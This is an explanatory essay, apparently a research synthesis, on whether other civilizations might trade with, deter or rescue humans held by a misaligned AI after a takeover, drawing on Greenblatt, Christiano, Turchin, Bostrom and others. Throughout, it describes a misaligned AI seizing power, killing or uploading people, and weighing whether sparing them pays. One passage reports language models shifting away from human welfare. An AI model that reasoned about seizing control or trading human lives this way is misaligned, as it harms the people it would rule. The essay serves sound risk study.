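# Whether other civilizations could act as patrons or protectors of humans subjugated by their own AI

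## The situation: an AI in control of Earth meets another civilization

Researchers who study AI risk have long discussed the possibility that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended, takes control of Earth and keeps it. Other researchers, including astronomers, physicists and economists, have tried to estimate when civilizations that spread through space would meet. Neither group has done much work on whether another civilization would help humans who survived under an AI's rule. A patron is a civilization that would spend resources or take risks to improve the treatment of humans held by another power.

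Most writing on this question is in forum posts and their comments, which the writers themselves often call quick or speculative. Work on expanding civilizations uses explicit models, but those models don't cover captives.

### From takeover to contact

The situation begins with an AI takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, uses "takeover" to mean misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power that Earth-originating civilizations hold. This excludes cases where the AIs acquire that power by trading with humans and then largely keep their side of the deal.

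Another civilization could help humans only if some survived the AI's takeover. Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people alive at the time would die, and that the chance of literal extinction is about one in four. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because humans would fight back. Some humans could survive under either guess.

Humans could survive in several forms. The AI might leave people living on Earth with no say in anything that matters, or ruin the biosphere and keep a population in a shelter. It might scan people's brains and run the scans as software, or store them unrun as brain-state records, which are detailed enough to run or rebuild a person's mind later. The discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post about human life under AI rule, includes an option that preserves less, in which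 the AI keeps only genetic data and internet archives and restarts humanity when convenient, which would kill everyone now living. The form matters to a would-be rescuer because a living population can suffer for as long as the AI keeps it, while an unrun record feels nothing and its holder can copy or sell it.

Meanwhile the AI expands. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) describes how a single actor could start a wave of settlement that spreads in every direction and occupies each galaxy it reaches. The wave would move at nearly the speed of the spacecraft, because flights between galaxies take far longer than the stops to build new craft.

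At some point the wave of colonization from Earth meets another one, at a frontier where the two territories touch. The outside power across the frontier may be a civilization that did not originate on Earth, or the AI that governs or has replaced that civilization. It could therefore be an AI that did to its makers what Earth's AI did to humans. It also would not necessarily have better weapons than Earth's AI. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence probably reaches the limits of technology long before it finishes colonizing, so neither side would have a technical edge at the frontier. If that is right, an analysis should not start from the familiar picture of rescue by a far more advanced race.

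The humans have a stake in this meeting because a takeover, by definition, leaves nobody on Earth with the power to reverse it. The AI might treat people well if its training left it with some regard for them. The same post argues, as reassurance, that AIs competent enough to prevent drift in their own values would indefinitely keep whatever regard they began with. But the reasoning also applies to an AI that began with none, and in that case an outsider is one of the few remaining sources of change.

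Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreement about the number of deaths from an AI takeover should change what anyone does today. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the comments on his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, writes that the survivors' exact fate matters little beside the loss of the rest of the reachable universe. A commenter replies that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. Greenblatt and Soares are discussing priorities before a takeover, which is a separate question from what survivors could hope for afterward.

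### What a patron could do

The simplest way for a patron to help is to trade with the AI, either for better treatment of its humans or for the humans themselves or their records. The patron needs no military strength, but it must have something the AI wants and enough interest in humans to trade it for them. Such a trade may not free the humans. Soares imagines aliens who buy humans and put them in a zoo.

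Better treatment could instead be one term of a larger settlement. Two expanding powers that meet must either fight over the space between them or agree on who gets what, and the patron could insist on a clause about the humans and concede something else in return. One issue is then whether the powers treat the humans as a party with claims of their own or as an object of the deal.

A patron could also protect the humans by threatening the AI. If the AI has not yet mistreated them but might, the patron could threaten to retaliate for any abuse. Strategists call this extended deterrence because the threat protects a third party. If the abuse is already under way, the patron would have to use threats to make the AI stop, which is called compellence. The threatened punishment could be war or exclusion from alliances or resource-sharing agreements.

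Last, a patron could take the humans away. It would have to win control of wherever the AI keeps them and get them out alive. That would be especially hard if war between such powers is defence-dominant, meaning territory is harder to take than to hold.

A patron can buy records at the frontier on the day of contact, if the AI carries copies there. But it can remove a population from Earth only after reaching Earth, and the distances are very large.

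### The scale in time and distance

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of when contact would come. It models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and stop only where they meet one another. An AI that took over Earth and then spread would be grabby. The paper concludes that such civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light and that Earth's descendants, if they expanded too, could meet another grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson's essay *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* rounds this to a billion years.

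The time to first contact varies widely within a single scenario. In one, where civilizations expand at half light speed, the middle half of simulated cases have first contact between about 0.5 and 2.2 billion years after a civilization starts out. In another, with expansion at three quarters of light speed and a different assumption about how life arises, that range is about 0.2 to 0.9 billion years.

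If an AI expands from Earth at half light speed for a billion years, its frontier will be about half a billion light-years away, ignoring the stretching of space. A patron there who asked how the humans on Earth were doing would wait about a billion years for the answer. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated that if a civilization expands faster than about 0.26 of light speed, no signal can ever reach its home galaxy from most of the volume it finally occupies. A bargain made far enough away could therefore do nothing for people on Earth, though it could still cover any records at the frontier.

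The billion-year figure depends on assumptions that other researchers dispute. Hanson and colleagues adopt the earlier idea that intelligent life requires several "hard steps", evolutionary events so improbable that they would usually take longer than a planet's habitable life. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may be no hard steps. On this account, humans appeared late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become fit for them. The paper presents this as a testable alternative and does not claim to have falsified the older model.

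The speed estimate also has a weak point. Hanson and colleagues infer fast expansion because astronomers see no alien territories in the sky, and slowly expanding ones would usually be visible long before they arrived. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine expansion might be hard to see, which would make an empty-looking sky weaker evidence of fast expansion. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility and accept that the sky would then no longer constrain the speed.

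Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, leaves out hard steps and uses three quantities: how often a galaxy launches a self-spreading wave, how fast the wave travels, and how early in cosmic history the launches can begin. At a tenth of light speed, launches from about one galaxy in a million would have filled half the universe by now. By Kipping's formula, ten times as many launches would fill 99.9% of the universe, and a tenth as many would fill about 7%. Nobody knows the true rate precisely enough to choose between these outcomes. Kipping also points out that there is no settled theory of how to reason from the fact that we exist to observe any of this. Hanson and colleagues need such reasoning when they treat humanity's date as typical. A billion years is a reasonable rough figure for the time until contact, but contact could come much later, or never.

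### Influence with and without a meeting

Even on the early estimates, the AI would have to keep its humans, or their records, for hundreds of millions of years before a patron could reach them. For comparison, animals have existed for only about 600 million years. A patron could help the humans only if the AI had some reason to keep them that long.

An AI that thinks it may someday meet another civilization might have a reason to preserve humans. It could keep them as goods to sell, or treat them decently so as to look trustworthy. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, a forum post on this idea, notes that the aliens need not exist, as long as the AI cannot rule them out. The incentive still comes from a possible real meeting, at which the other side could reward the AI or retaliate. This is causal trade, meaning exchange between parties that can communicate or meet.

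Acausal trade is often discussed alongside meetings between civilizations, but it requires no meeting. *Acausal trade*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two agents who each work out what the other would want and do it, although they may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists. Each cooperates because it expects the other to have predicted its choice and acted accordingly, not because of reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. A related proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds, relies on similarity between agents. If distant agents reason much as one agent does, its decision to cooperate is evidence that they cooperate too. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an explainer that Chi Nguyen co-wrote, says explicitly that this involves no physical or causal interaction. Such arrangements might achieve something for humans,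 but they involve no shared border and no visitor who could inspect how the AI treats humans.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes a more concrete version that uses simulations. It suggests that a human civilization that manages to build an AI sharing its aims should later use a little of its wealth to simulate societies on the verge of building AI. When a misaligned AI takes over inside a simulation, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must leave the humans in peace and rewrite its own code so that it never harms them, and it must do so before it becomes capable enough to find out whether its world is real. The simulators give an AI that passes ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails can expect, at best, a server to run on. A misaligned AI on the real Earth could not tell whether it was in a simulation, so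 it would have reason to give up one planet for a good chance at ten. Matolcsi considers this basically the same as acausal trade. The simulators would be the heirs of a luckier humanity, or of a species much like it, and they would never meet the AI that controls the real Earth. Soares doubts that they would have enough to offer, or would choose to use it this way.

### Where opinions divide

Greenblatt argues that outside powers might well trade with the AI to keep humans alive. Sparing them would take a minute share of the AI's resources, so a few interested parties could be enough. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar argument in reply to Soares, saying that when so little is required, even faint motives matter. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* emphasizes the long wait before contact, during which an AI unsure whom it will meet might spare its makers to avoid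 later retaliation or exclusion. Soares grants that an AI might save brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he finds hopes of this kind relatively implausible and would not count an optimized facsimile of humanity as survival.

Much of the disagreement is about who would be at the frontier. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes objects that kindness would not be enough, because the aliens would have to mind the absence of humans in particular, even if a trillion happy beings lived somewhere else. Other questions are what threats or force could achieve between powers with equal technology, and whether a border bargain would cover humans at all. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* concedes that humans might matter to the negotiators about as much as honey bees have mattered to people. No one has observed a meeting of this kind, so the nearest evidence is what states on Earth have done,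 and failed to do, for people under another state's control.

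## The view that outside powers would pay to keep humans alive

Greenblatt expects that an AI with no reason to spare people would kill them, most likely as a side effect of its industry. It might boil the oceans, or take the biosphere apart for energy and material. But he argues that the AI would give up so little by avoiding this that a small payment from another civilization could make it worthwhile.

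### What humans would cost the AI

The AI's main loss from keeping humans alive is time. While it holds back its industry to get people out of the way, the expansion of the universe carries some distant galaxies permanently beyond its reach. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and that the AI would lose probably well under a billionth of the resources it will eventually have. For scale, a month is about one twelve-billionth of a billion years.

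In the comments on the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt describes the AI building at full speed until it has enough industry to make shelters, pausing to move people into them, and then finishing its expansion. The people would live, though the oceans might still boil. To spare the Earth as well, the AI would have to do more of its early growth in space, which he guesses would delay it by less than three years and probably less than one. He still expects the AI to give up only about a billionth of its resources.

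According to the notes, preserving humans as uploads, or brain scans run as software, might take only about a trillionth of the AI's resources, but the comments give some reason to doubt this. The AI would have to round people up and scan them before they die, and Greenblatt thinks this would delay it about as much as sheltering them would. If so, uploading people would not use a thousand times fewer resources than keeping them physically alive. Long-term upkeep matters little in either case, since he estimates that giving humans a whole star permanently would use less than one part in a hundred billion billion of the AI's resources.

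Christiano had reached a similar figure in 2023, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans. He thought even a moderately advanced civilization could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and have almost nothing to fear from living humans. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans.

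These are guesses, but the argument can still hold if they are far off. If keeping humans alive took a hundred times the estimated resources, it would still take only a ten-millionth of what the AI stands to own.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that half of all people would die in an AI takeover, with a one-in-four chance of extinction. He builds up to these figures in steps. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares a little or because someone would compensate it. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that the AI has a motive and that it is enough.

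There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources, which slightly improves the odds of survival. He estimates about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The rest of the deaths in his total come from the takeover itself and from the possibility that the AI actively wants people dead.

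He counts people as dead if the AI uploads them against their will and they would still object after thinking it over. He defines extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years of the takeover. No patron is likely to arrive that soon, so outside payment can improve these odds only if the AI expects it and acts accordingly.

The 85% covers every kind of motive, so it is not an estimate of outside help. Greenblatt later gave separate figures in the Redwood Research comments. He put a 35% chance on the AI itself caring enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of its resources on keeping humans alive, and a 75% chance on trade giving it a reason to spend that much. The 75% is conditional on the AI caring about acausal trade and on nobody else offering more for some other outcome.

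The 75% also includes acausal deals and simulators of the kind Matolcsi proposes, so even that figure is not the chance that a civilization at the frontier would pay. Greenblatt does not say how much of it comes from aliens the AI actually encounters.

If the two chances were independent and both conditions held, at least one motive would be present about 84% of the time, close to his original 85%. But Greenblatt agrees that the chances are linked. If humans, on reflection, did not care about rescuing other humans, that would be evidence against AIs being kind and against anyone paying to keep humans alive. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he also gives a different figure for the AI's own kindness, roughly 50%.

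The commenter on the Redwood Research post who doubted that aliens would miss humans in particular gives very different estimates. They assign 5–10% to trade with aliens, counting deals made with or without a meeting, and at most 10–15% to the AI having any of these motives.

### Why anyone would pay

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano equates a trillionth of humanity's resources with about $100 a year for the whole species. He thinks most societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of things they hardly care about, such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

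Christiano was writing about the AI's own motives. He argued that an AI with messy preferences would probably have some faint concern for the civilization that made it. The same reasoning extends to a patron, and it is probably more convincing there if the patron is at all like a human society, because human societies are his only evidence. That evidence is fairly thin, since he judges what people would be willing to spend but gives no figures for what they do spend on strangers who can give nothing back. He also points out that when the stakes are this low, a tiny preference against humans would count just as much as one in their favor.

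A patron might be easier to find than a kind AI because there could be many candidates. One commenter on the same post asked why aliens would be more likely to want humans in a zoo than the AI would be to keep a zoo itself, and answered that there are more aliens, so some might care even if the average one doesn't. Greenblatt relies on the same point in the Redwood Research notes when he argues that a few interested parties could be enough.

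If civilizations' attitudes toward humans are independent, having more of them makes it more likely that at least one cares. For example, if each has a one-in-ten chance of caring, the chance that at least one does is about 65% for ten civilizations and about 96% for thirty. But their attitudes may be correlated. If advanced minds generally lose interest in weak strangers, meeting thirty civilizations would hardly improve the chance of finding one that cares.

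Also, the AI can trade only with civilizations it can reach. Greenblatt partly addresses this by including payments to third parties that trade with the AI, so a civilization that doesn't border the AI's territory could pay it through a neighbor. Each intermediary would add delay and probably take a cut.

With more buyers, requests might also conflict. A commenter on the Redwood Research post points out that some aliens might prefer an untouched stored copy of humanity to a living one that had developed for millions of years in poor conditions. Greenblatt replies that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for humans as death. His notes do mention one such case, in which someone pays to have humans harmed as a threat.

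### A worked example

An AI that cares only about its own resources should keep humans alive if the payment it expects is larger than the resources needed to keep them alive. The expected payment is the chance of meeting another civilization, times the chance that this civilization cares whether humans survive, times the amount it would offer.

Suppose, for illustration only, that the chance of contact is 0.5, the chance that the other side cares is 0.1, and the offer is a millionth of the AI's resources. Nobody has good estimates for any of these values. With them, the AI can expect to receive 5 parts in 100 million of its resources, which is fifty times the billionth it would give up to keep people alive. If the AI will eventually own a billion galaxies, it gives up one galaxy to spare humans, and the patron's offer of 1,000 galaxies is worth 50 to it on average.

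The offer could be much smaller and still work. With the same chances, the AI breaks even at an offer of one part in 50 million, or 20 galaxies. If the patron is about as rich as the AI, that is like humanity spending roughly $2 million a year, on Christiano's conversion. But an offer of only a trillionth would be too small. After allowing for the odds, it would be worth one part in 20 trillion to the AI, which doesn't cover even uploads. So the patron has to care much more than the minimum in Christiano's argument, although the amount is still small.

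All this assumes that the AI values a payment in a billion years as much as one today. If it discounts the future by one part in 100 million each year, a payment a billion years away keeps only about 1/22,000 of its value, and the expected payment falls to about 2 parts in a trillion. That may cover stored records or uploads, but it is far too little for living people.

| Yearly discount | Expected payment, as a share of the AI's resources | Enough for living people (a billionth)? | Enough for uploads (a trillionth)? |
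|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 in 100 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in a billion | 1.8 in 100 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 100 million | 2.3 in a trillion | No | Yes |
| 2 in 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | No | No |

The expected payment stops covering the cost of keeping people alive once the AI discounts the future by more than about 4 parts in a billion per year. The date of contact matters just as much. If the AI discounts at 10 parts in a billion per year but meets the patron after only 200 million years, at the early end of Hanson and colleagues' range, the expected payment is about seven times the cost. If they meet after 2 billion years, the payment is worth almost nothing to the AI.

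### Impatience and other ways the deal could fail

Greenblatt recognizes that an impatient AI could kill humans despite having a small motive to spare them. In the Redwood Research notes, he describes an AI as effectively impatient if it would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. That threshold is reasonable for an AI that spares humans out of mild sympathy, because the delay is all it gives up.

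Greenblatt's threshold for patience is much too loose to ensure that an AI would care about a payment from a distant patron. Losing one part in a million of the payment's value each month comes to about 12 parts in a million each year. At that rate, a payment a billion years away has no value, and even one 10 million years away has practically none. Matolcsi's simulators avoid the problem because they would hand over the planets soon after the AI passed their test.

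Greenblatt also argues that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a long campaign for power and is more likely to accept a deal from humans. This argument applies mainly to strong impatience. The AI in the example discounts at only one part in 100 million a year, so a decade's delay would reduce the value of what it would gain by only a ten-millionth, and it would have almost as much reason to take over as a perfectly patient AI.

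The discount could also come from risk. Suppose there is a one-in-100-million chance each year that an accident kills the humans or that the AI loses the territory where it keeps them. That risk would reduce the expected payment just as impatience would. The patron's offer therefore matters only if the AI is confident that its whole arrangement will last for an extremely long time.

Competition between AIs could make each of them lose more by sparing humans. If several AIs are racing to expand and cannot agree to slow down together, one that stops for a month may lose a large share of everything to its rivals. Going a few days faster can gain a single AI a great deal, even though it gains the AIs as a group almost nothing. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

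The AI might also never get around to keeping humans alive. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations are bad at pursuing very small priorities that take few resources and have little to do with their other work. He thinks an AI in the middle of a vast industrial expansion might be better placed to pursue them, and he considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

### Whether a billionth is a small amount

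A commenter on the Redwood Research post objects that a billionth of the AI's resources is a large amount. If the AI can reach a billion galaxies, a billionth is a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. The AI would have to prefer a surviving humanity to anything else it could do with that galaxy. The commenter compares this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. On this view, a small motive is normally not enough, and the AI would also need some taste for variety before it set anything aside for humans.

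Another commenter makes the same point with a calculation about computing. The commenter allots each person a hundred times their body weight in matter and assumes the AI could instead turn that matter into the best computer physics seems likely to permit. Keeping one person alive for one second would then mean forgoing as much computing as all of today's computers could do in about 3 billion years. An AI that values computation above all would notice that loss, even if it were a tiny fraction of what the universe could provide.

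Greenblatt replies that by caring slightly he means that an AI will spend a billionth or a trillionth of its resources on humans, however rich it is. The commenter is describing a slight preference with a fixed value, which is outweighed as soon as the alternative is worth more. Greenblatt accepts that an AI with only that sort of preference might let humans die, and that an AI concerned purely with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favor the people who already existed.

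But Greenblatt thinks proportional caring is fairly natural. He says that even people with rather utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter answers that this describes some human behavior but is a poor fit for an AI trained by reinforcement learning. Another reply argues that a mind so insensitive to scale would be worse at many other things, which makes the trait unlikely in a superintelligence. Greenblatt concludes only that it is plausible that an AI's values would not scale up in this simple way, and he doesn't think anyone can rule it out.

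Neither side can point to an actual superintelligence to settle this. But the objection is much stronger against relying on the AI's own kindness than against relying on payment. An AI that values every galaxy equally has no reason to give one up out of slight sympathy. Even if it doesn't care about humans at all, it has an excellent reason to give one up for an expected return of 50 galaxies, as long as it is patient and believes the payment will come.

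In the example, the patron still has to give up 1,000 galaxies, or at least 20, for a species it has never met. If, like the AI, it values every galaxy equally and has only a slight preference for saving humans, it will keep its galaxies, for the same reason that the shopper never buys apples. So the trade requires proportional caring in the patron, though not in the AI. Whether such patrons exist depends on what kinds of minds end up controlling other parts of the universe. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings care about things like human survival. He suggests that even if building a safe AI is very hard, more competent aliens may have managed it, or there may be AIs that care a little.

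### Survival without control

The claim is about keeping people alive and covers little about how they would live. Humans would remain powerless, and Greenblatt expects the future as a whole to be much worse than one in which they kept control. The payment in the example is only for survival, and a patron that wanted humans to have their freedom, or a meaningful share of the universe, would have to offer far more.

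Payments this small also would not protect many people during the takeover. According to the Redwood Research notes, a very small motive is unlikely to prevent killings that help the AI win or hold on to power. In the example, with no discounting, the expected payment is worth one part in 20 million of the AI's resources. If killing everyone improved the AI's chance of securing those resources by more than one in 20 million, it would do better to kill them and give up the payment.

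Those who think outside payment could work do not recommend counting on it. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that the probability of billions of deaths was unacceptably high whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, and that he cared about whether humanity built a flourishing civilization as well as whether people survived. Greenblatt called it "totally insane to depend on this" or to think that it makes the situation acceptable.

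## The view that expected contact would restrain the AI beforehand

An AI that doesn't know whom it will meet might spare its makers as a precaution, in case a future neighbor judges it by how it treated them. This could protect humans even if no other civilization ever came, whereas trading for their safety works only if some civilization is willing to give up galaxies for them.

*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* develops this argument at length. Turchin (2021) had already made much of the same case in *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter to AIs written in the hope that they would read it early in their development.

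### Sparing humans as a hedge

An AI that spares humans can still kill them later, but an AI that kills them can't bring them back if it finds that it needed them. Turchin uses this difference to answer a standard objection to arguments from small chances of large consequences. These arguments resemble Pascal's wager, which holds that even a slim chance of infinite reward justifies the effort of believing in God. The objection is that such arguments tend to cancel out, since for every story in which sparing humans saves the AI, someone can invent one in which it dooms the AI. Turchin replies that an AI that spares humans for now can still act on either story.

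This reasoning supports storing people about as well as letting them live, since an AI that only wanted to keep its options open could freeze everyone. Turchin's letter asks an AI that must kill humans to do it reversibly. Chakrabarti (2025) revises *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a 2023 letter by James Miller and colleagues. The revision asks an AI set on destruction to make sure first that it could restore the Earth, and warns that people rebuilt afterward would trust it less.

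Reputation gives the AI more reason to keep people alive and well. According to *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, other powers might take an AI that killed its makers for a ruthless maximizer, or for one that cannot plan ahead, and attack or exclude it. The AI would have most to fear from an alien AI that still shares the aims of the aliens who made it, because that AI might punish the abuse of makers on principle. If enough AIs reason this way, sparing one's makers could become a general norm, with penalties for breaking it.

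Most of these observers need not care about humans, just as an employer can refuse to hire an embezzler without caring about the embezzler's last employer.

Chakrabarti adds a reason for an AI to spare its makers that doesn't depend on aliens. An expanding AI will send out agents so distant that it can't control them, and over time their goals may drift from its own. Sparing its makers might help establish a norm that protects it from these agents. But this assumes that the agents would learn from its example, and an AI able to design them could presumably give them such a rule directly.

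### How the AI's way of deciding matters

An AI that follows causal decision theory picks the act that it expects to cause the best results. It spares humans if it thinks this will lead someone to reward it or refrain from attacking it. An AI that follows evidential decision theory picks the act that is the best evidence of good results, even if the act doesn't cause them. It might spare humans because AIs that do so probably fare well with others. But it might kill them if it thinks that ruthless AIs are the ones that survive.

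Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that uses the same decision procedure. An AI using this theory might reason that if it spares its makers, similar AIs elsewhere will show similar restraint, and it might prefer to live among such AIs.

*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* rates the incentive as strongest under functional decision theory and weakest under causal decision theory. This ranking is misleading for a patron that might actually arrive, because a causal reasoner has plenty of reason to fear a visitor who could find out what it did and retaliate. The other theories strengthen the incentive mainly where AIs' choices are linked without any contact, which requires several further assumptions. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 forum post, points out that the AI must see its treatment of its creators as evidence of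 what similar AIs do elsewhere, be unsure enough for that evidence to matter, and care about what happens across the universe.

### Turchin's estimate

In a forum comment, Turchin roughly estimated how much an AI would reduce the risk to its own survival by sparing humans. He argued that a young AI should see at least a 10% chance that it is in a simulation and about a 10% chance that it will meet aliens. In each case, he put the chance that preserving humans makes a difference at 10%. That gives 1% for each case, so sparing humans would remove about a 2% risk to the AI's survival. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that sparing them would take perhaps a billionth of the AI's resources.

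Turchin's estimate of the chance of being in a simulation is lower than some others, including the one in his own open letter, which puts it above 50%, and perhaps above 99% for an AI that accepts Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. That argument holds that if advanced civilizations run many simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours are simulated. Bostrom used to put the chance at 20–30%, according to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, but now declines to give a figure. Only the 1% from aliens is relevant to whether humans could have patrons, because simulators are not a neighboring civilization.

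The chance of meeting aliens could be much higher or lower than 10%. If Hanson and colleagues are right, an AI that expands from Earth will very probably meet aliens, but Bostrom doubts that the observable universe contains any other civilization.

Even with large errors of this sort, the estimate favors sparing people. Suppose that only aliens count, that they would take a hundredth of the AI's resources rather than destroy it, and that the punishment would come in a billion years. Suppose also that the AI discounts the future by one part in 100 million per year. The expected loss is still about 4.5 billionths of its resources, more than four times what it gives up by sparing people.

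If Turchin's figures are right, the 2% risk would also protect people during the takeover much better than payment would. In the earlier example, the AI would kill everyone if that improved its chance of winning by more than one in 20 million. With a 2% risk, it would do so only if the improvement were more than about 2%.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the chance that preserving humans harms the AI. Its 10% chance that preserving them makes a difference counts only the cases where it helps. If there is also a 10% chance of harm, the expected benefit is zero, and if the chance of harm is 11%, the AI should kill them. Since sparing people takes so little, even a tiny difference between the two chances would determine whether the AI should do it, and nobody knows which one is larger. Turchin's point about irreversibility helps here, because an AI can usually wait to find out. It helps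 less if living humans are dangerous in the meantime, for example because they might build a second AI. Turchin replies that the AI could make this risk as small as it liked, which is plausible once it has confined people, but not while it is still fighting them.

Turchin doesn't think this is a reason for complacency. He calls it plan D, a fallback in case alignment, a pause in development, and attempts to contain or destroy the AI all fail.

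### Warning aliens in advance

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (2025) proposes that humans strengthen the incentive by sending a message while they still control the radio transmitters. The message would warn that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI and advise against running code or building machines from later transmissions. Humans would also ask the recipients to treat an AI more favorably if it treated its creators well, and promise to do the same for any AI the recipients create.

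The proposal favors distant targets such as the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away. A round trip at light speed would take 5 million years, so an AI on Earth would have to wait that long before it could infer anything from Andromeda's silence, and would have a reason to be careful until then. The warning would also arrive about 280,000 years before ships traveling at 90% of light speed, or about 25,000 years before ships traveling at 99%, which would give the recipients time to prepare. In the discussion of the proposal, a supporter hopes the recipients would hold off the AI and then avenge humanity if it had been exterminated.

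Critics doubt that anyone would receive the message. One asked for a rough calculation of what $50 million could send to Andromeda and how large a receiver would have to be, but nobody in the discussion produced one. A supporter answered that advanced civilizations would have bigger receivers, perhaps the size of a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to capture its light. Andromeda is about 600,000 times as far away as the nearest star, and a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver there would have to be 600,000 times as wide to collect the same power. If a 100-meter dish at the nearest star could just pick up the message, Andromeda would need one about 60,000 kilometers across, which is nearly five times the width of the Earth but far smaller than a Dyson sphere. Another critic asked why anyone would bother to build such a receiver and point it at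 Earth.

One commenter also argued that a civilization would need the warning only during the few centuries between inventing radio and either destroying itself or growing wiser, so the chance of reaching one at that time is close to zero. Supporters reply that the message could also ask for help, which older civilizations would be better able to give. Nobody knows whether aliens could read the message. The proposal suggests CosmicOS, an artificial language meant to be understandable to anyone who knows physics and computing, but nobody in the discussion knew of a test in which even human physicists had deciphered it unaided.

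A defender of the proposal replies that these objections miss the point, because the broadcast is really meant for the AI on Earth. The defender compares it to a man shouting out of a window that an intruder named Jack is about to kill him. The man doesn't know whether any police are outside, but he hopes that Jack will hesitate.

Signal strength still matters under this reply. A superintelligence could work out how far the message carries and how large a dish would be needed to detect it. If almost nobody could detect it, the message shouldn't worry the AI much. And if aliens are advanced enough to be watching Earth already, as another critic objected, they don't need the message, so sending it changes nothing.

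The warning could weaken the incentive it is meant to create. The proposal concedes that recipients might distrust every later signal from Earth, which would be a drawback if humans went on to build a safe AI. They would presumably also distrust an unsafe AI's evidence that its humans were alive and well, so the AI would have less to gain by looking after those humans.

### The cosmic host and observers already present

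The broadcast is a request that strangers adopt a rule, but shared rules might already exist. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilizations, superintelligent AIs, simulators or gods. If its members share norms, a newcomer would have prudential reasons to respect them, because the host could affect the newcomer's interests. The newcomer might also have moral reasons, much as a visitor has reason to follow house rules.

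Bostrom bases his confidence that a host exists mostly on the simulation argument, the possibility that the universe is infinite, and multiverse theories, all of which allow for members that no ship from Earth could reach. Many members of such a host could never arrive at a frontier, so they could influence Earth's AI only through something close to acausal trade.

The host's norms may also not protect humans. Bostrom allows that the host might care about the welfare of beings outside its control, and he expects it to like newcomers that cooperate and don't want unlimited resources. But he also considers a host made up mostly of misaligned AIs. If such AIs tend to end up with the same goal, they might prefer Earth's AI to be misaligned too. Such a host would have no obvious reason to object to the humans' subjugation.

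An AI that defers to the host will not necessarily be kinder to people, and an experiment in *What can we say about the cosmic host* gives a small reason for concern. Language models playing delegates with different philosophical views amended a set of principles for an AI. Another model then merged the amendments, assuming either a 10% or a 90% chance that the host exists. The 90% version gave much less weight to human welfare, as the post's writer had expected. Three models then faced 30 moral dilemmas, choosing among responses that favored human welfare, less suffering, or the host. Gemini 3 Pro moved furthest toward the host's side under the 90% version, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed strongly pro-human and GPT-5.1 mostly chose to reduce suffering. The dilemmas were designed to set human welfare against larger stakes, so the results reveal little about cases where sparing humans would require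 almost no sacrifice.

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* suggests that aliens may already be watching Earth in secret and would be unlikely to let an AI consume the galaxy, though they might stop it by destroying everything on the planet. Chakrabarti reasons that any watchers evidently tolerate life on Earth, since it still exists, but the AI can't know how they would react if it wiped out humans.

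This view is strongest if other civilizations are watching from nearby. They could punish the AI at once, so the threat could deter even an AI that cared little about the distant future, and they could see for themselves how people were living. But there is no evidence that such watchers exist, and if they do, they have stayed hidden through every war and famine in recorded history. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes a theory by John Smart that would explain their silence. In his theory, advanced civilizations avoid even sending messages to younger ones, because contact would make them all more alike. Watchers with that policy might not intervene to save humanity, even if they regretted its loss.

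### Whether sparing humans shows anything

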